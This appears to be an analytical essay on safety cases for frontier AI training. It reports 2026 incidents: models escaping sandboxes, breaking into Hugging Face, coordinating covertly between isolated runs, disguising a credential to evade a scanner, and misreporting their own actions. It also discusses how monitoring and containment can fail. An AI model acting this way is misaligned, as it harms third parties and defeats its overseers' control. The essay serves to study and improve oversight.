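The risk models and proxy tasks are still useful because they describe what safeguards now have to prevent. The sideclaims about testing matter less when the model succeeds at a task than when it fails. If a model takes over a network, testers do not need to ask whether they drew out its full ability, but they should still check that it did not cheat and that the network was realistic.

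The developer has to drop the inability step, along with the words "even absent safeguards". A control argument can replace it, for example that filters block dangerous requests and that only approved users have access to the model's full abilities. The new list of ways the argument could fail would include users tricking the filters, thieves copying the model and approved users misusing it, and the developer would again have to show that the list is complete. An inability argument may still work for a much weaker model, as long as its tests account for the tools and budgets that attackers now have.

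The monitoring branch never depended on the model being incapable, so it still stands, and its defeaters still apply. But a developer can't take a model offline once anyone can download and run it. In a 2026 comparison, AISI found that the most cyber-capable open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed the strongest closed models by four to seven months. Withdrawing a closed model would therefore keep its abilities from attackers for only a limited time.

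Open-weight models also make the unclear baseline important. Nearly any strong model now gives uplift to a non-expert who has only a search engine, but a new model similar in ability to GLM-5.2 gives almost none to a non-expert who already has GLM-5.2. The new model's developer could therefore claim to add no unacceptable risk. If ten developers each made that claim about a small improvement on what was already available, every claim might be true even though attackers became far more capable over the ten releases.

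## Completeness and doubt in AI developers' safety documents

Once a model can help with serious cyberattacks, its developer has to rely on safeguards, which must work during training and testing as well as after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, gives the company's early guidelines for arguing that such safeguards work. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

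OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases, but it does not appear to have published one for a training run. Outsiders can judge the guidelines but not the arguments that OpenAI's managers accept.

### Three safeguards and an open list of threats

The technical safeguards are alignment (training the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in the Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises tests, attack their own sandboxes (restricted computing environments meant to isolate a model) to find gaps, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.

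These are defences. To conclude that a run is safe, a team would also need to list what could go wrong, show which safeguard deals with each item, and support the sideclaim that nothing serious is missing. OpenAI seems aware of this. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the operational guidelines include an item called "residual risk completeness", along with "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. He still worries about relying on enumeration. He calls the guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

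The guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment. The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November cover both, and the most important safeguards differ by stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment matters more once the model has wider access.

This arrangement needs a sideclaim that evidence of good behaviour inside a sandbox still applies when the model moves to a stage where it can use an employee's files. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model can fail here. OpenAI withheld it in September because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company hopes to train later models from the same base model. A safety case for one of those would have to argue either that the faults came from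 Astra's later training and not from the base model, or that new training removes them.

### Who accepts the remaining doubt

OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case for a training run, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers responsible for a run would also answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents.

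A veto guards well against one optimistic manager but less well against an assumption that all the managers share, and they all work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. If incidents count in performance reviews, a manager might also prefer not to find any.

Other documents give the final decision to different people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets company leaders reject the recommendations of their safety advisers. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the equivalent rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind:

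| Document | What the developer has to show or do | Threats it considers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines, 2026 | Argue that a reinforcement learning run is safe enough to continue | An open list, with an item on completeness | Several managers, each with a veto |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | "Sufficiently minimize" the risks of highly capable models | Capabilities above a High or Critical threshold | Company leaders, with oversight by a board committee |
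| Anthropic's policy, as of 2025 | Explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels | "The most immediate and relevant risks" | The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust become involved in high-risk cases |
| Google DeepMind's policy, as of 2025 | Prepare a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | Capabilities that reach the threshold | One or more internal councils |

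Anthropic's wording avoids the completeness problem by claiming to cover only the most immediate risks. Such a case can be true and well supported even if a slower or stranger risk remains. This is more honest than claiming to have found every risk, but it doesn't entail that the model is safe, so someone still has to knowingly accept any risks the case doesn't cover.

Google DeepMind has published a safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside reviewers found what was in effect an unlabelled assumption in it.

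### When the sandbox was not isolated

A test of a model's hacking ability is supposed to be harmless because the model attacks only practice systems. Let P be "this test cannot harm a real system", let C be "every target in the test environment is a practice system", and let S be "the model cannot reach anything outside the environment". The argument is S → (C → P), but S turned out to be false several times in 2026.

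OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one fairly mild case. The company had told a model to post the results of an internal evaluation only to Slack, its internal messaging system, but the task's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the task's instructions, found a weakness in its sandbox after about an hour, and published its work.

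Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. Even a sandbox with a hole in it would have held models that didn't look for one, so their failure to get out was almost no evidence that the sandbox would hold a more persistent model. OpenAI could easily have mistaken that failure for evidence that the sandbox was secure.

In July, OpenAI models under evaluation got onto the internet, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI calls this its most severe incident of the kind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It restructured its research systems and extended monitoring to most deployments of its frontier models, including all internal ones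 that use tools. Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

For the Hugging Face evaluation, P is false, because real systems came to harm. For other evaluations that used the same isolation without incident, P is only unsupported. They may have been harmless, but the argument no longer shows it. Several other claims lost support too:

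- **The score reflects the model's own work.** In another OpenAI case, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. Where a model might have succeeded, its score no longer shows that it solved the problem itself.
- **Separate runs are independent.** OpenAI found models using an internal software store as a message board between training samples that were supposed to be isolated. Suppose a model without the relevant ability succeeds by luck 10% of the time. Three independent successes would happen by luck once in 1,000 attempts. If the second and third runs copied the first, the figure is one in ten.
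- **Only models above the Critical threshold need special safeguards during development.** The Preparedness Framework requires such safeguards once a model reaches that level. OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Claims that the models are capable kept their support, because a break-in is good evidence of the ability to break in, regardless of how it affects the rest of the score.

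### Repairing the claim of isolation

After the July incident, OpenAI paused work that let models run code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the tighter network restrictions and stronger isolation that followed. OpenAI restarted work in stages, and in August many Astra workloads were still waiting for an environment that met the new standard.

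IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training again got limited access to the internet, using a flaw in the network configuration, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Engineers had closed the routes they knew about, but the model found one they didn't know about. The claim that a model cannot get out covers every possible route, so it has the same weakness as a claim that a hazard list is complete.

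OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Failed escape attempts are much better evidence that a sandbox is secure than the absence of escapes by models that weren't trying. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts and on whether the attackers are as capable as the model in training. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is roughly 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. A training run with a million episodes could still produce 1,000 escapes at that rate. A model that improves during training may also surpass the ones that tested its sandbox. The guidelines partly allow for this by recommending that developers use versions saved during the training run as attackers.

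The other solution is to add protections besides isolation. Suppose a sandbox fails in one run in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 2,000. But a model able to escape may also be good at hiding. One of OpenAI's models disguised a credential to avoid detection by a security scanner, and openly explained that this was the purpose. If monitoring misses half of escapes, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 200. The argument for several layers of protection therefore needs a sideclaim about how their failures are related, which seems hard to support without observing more failures.

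Monitoring also has to be quick enough. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That allows up to an hour, about as long as the earlier model took to find a hole in its sandbox. By November, the company had a system that could stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, so nearly all the delay is in noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, which addresses part of that delay.

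### Counting a failure that did no harm

Before letting employees use the persistent model again, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which had no effect because the command timed out.

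Calling this "low severity" may describe the outcome reasonably, but a safety case must account for what could have happened. A time-out is a safeguard only if someone designed it to be one. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the training guidelines, arguing that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even when something prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. Engineers would get many more data points from counting attempts than from counting harm, and they would not have to wait for someone to get hurt.

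OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It therefore favours iterative deployment, which means giving a few people access, watching closely, and using whatever goes wrong to improve the tests. David Robinson, who helped to write the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, thinks this is no longer enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* describes an article in which he argues that developers should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds models back when it needs to.

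The disagreement depends largely on how bad the first failure can be. Learning from failures works well when they are small and the developer can reverse them. A public post on GitHub roughly meets that standard, although other people had already copied the model's idea by the time OpenAI withdrew the post. Breaking into another company does not meet it, because that company never agreed to take part in the experiment.

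### Has AI safety borrowed too little from engineering?

Robinson's comparison fits the views of Feakins and colleagues. They object that most AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model, and they also question how these cases divide up the work. They criticise Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. The same objection could be made against OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, though a separate case can be useful if someone checks the connections between stages, such as the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra.

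They also find that AI researchers sometimes put evidence directly under a claim without an argument to explain why it is relevant. They cite the cyber template, where a claim about novel attacks has evidence but no argument beneath it. This criticism is fair, and it would also apply under Assurance 2.0.

Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm, and who decides. In ordinary safety engineering, any potential source of harm is a hazard, and engineers assess its severity separately. A developer that starts with catastrophes may never record a minor fault that later becomes catastrophic.

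Catastrophic risk is also a problem for the engineers' usual method, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite. They suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle eases this problem. But if severity is infinite, any reduction in probability is infinitely valuable, and no cost is disproportionate to it. The principle helps only after someone has given the catastrophe a finite value or set a maximum acceptable probability.

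They propose a case in Goal Structuring Notation, with the goal that a frontier system has no catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, during deployment and afterwards, which shows how evidence from the whole life of a model could fit together. The two events are only examples, so a real case would need many more, and a sideclaim that the list is complete. Better engineering practice alone would not supply the evidence for that sideclaim.

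### Two sceptics and the reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, and that his criticism applies to documents written at the end to justify a decision. They recommend hazard logs, which record each hazard and who is dealing with it. Their reply is convincing only if the log also includes unfavourable evidence. Having a log is not enough, since the Nimrod's flawed safety case also had a hazard record.

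Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading of British military practice, where evaluation continues until equipment leaves service. They are probably right about what the rules require, but whether a company under commercial pressure would keep testing a model that already has an approved case depends on who can make it do so.

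### Templates for AI safety cases

A different response is to adapt the safety case to AI. Lee and colleagues identify two difficulties with the older approach besides the lack of a full specification. There is often no correct answer to test a model against, and a company may build its product on another company's model, which can change without notice.

The templates classify the claims, arguments and evidence a safety case can use. Four patterns show how to combine them for recurring problems: finding and assessing new capabilities, comparing a system with what it replaces, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold. The worked example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

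The comparison pattern is useful when nobody knows the right answer. A government could compare the system's scores with those of its existing evaluators. This supports the claim that the system is no worse than the existing process, which is weaker than the claim that it is safe, especially if the existing process was poor. Small losses can also add up if each new version is compared only with the last.

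A template helps an author remember to fill in each part of the argument, but it can't show that the categories cover every threat. Lee and colleagues present their classifications as descriptive and expect them to overlap. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into fixed standards, since the approach exists partly to avoid fixed rules. But they also hope to develop argument patterns for language models, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

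### An argument from honesty

A developer can also argue about one property of the model instead of listing threats. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might secretly sabotage that research. The company trains the agent by debate, in which copies of a model argue about an answer and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that the judge can follow the argument even when it couldn't find the answer alone.

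The safety case rests on four main claims:

- the agent has become good at the debate game;
- being good at the game means that it is mostly honest;
- it will not become much less honest while in use;
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

If the agent is honest, nobody has to list every way it could sabotage research by deceiving people. But the argument then depends on premises that nobody yet knows how to establish. The second claim is probably the most difficult, since a skilled debater might win with an argument whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can find. The paper acknowledges this and presents its sketch as a set of research problems which, if solved, could make the argument compelling. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the case contains unfinished claims, but it identifies them explicitly.

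The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers a week and one in 1,000 is dishonest. Those ten dishonest answers may do little damage if they are spread among thousands of small experiments, but a single one about whether a sandbox is secure could be enough to cause an incident like those of 2026.

### Limiting what nobody can foresee

If the threats from advanced AI cannot be listed, another option is to limit the AI itself. In a proposal of 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want common limits on how far systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor a model before taking it past the first capability threshold, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's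 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

A limit like this could reduce the number of unforeseen threats, but it needs a good measure of capability. OpenAI proposes perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would have trouble comparing their figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same, so the sideclaim that nothing below the threshold is dangerous would depend heavily on the other evaluations.

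### Outside reviewers and legal duties

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
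- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- people could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim matters most, because the second and third partly depend on it. If models could plan subversion without leaving a trace, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. The first claim would not rule out subversion either, since a model might acquire a bad aim by accident even if nothing in its training rewarded subversion.

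Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess, which is a useful way to record doubt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge the result. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

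Reporting failures is also mostly voluntary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six incident reports, commits the company to disclosing straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need minor investigation within 12, though larger investigations can take longer. The industry has no common standard, and Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have all reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Late reports matter to other developers' safety cases because a model's escape from one company's sandbox is a defeater for every argument that relies on a similar sandbox.

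Current legal duties do not obviously fill these gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, applies its risk processes to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. It is unclear whether this wording covers a model still in training, like the one that reached the internet on 20 September. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and that body could decide what a training safety case must contain before any law does.
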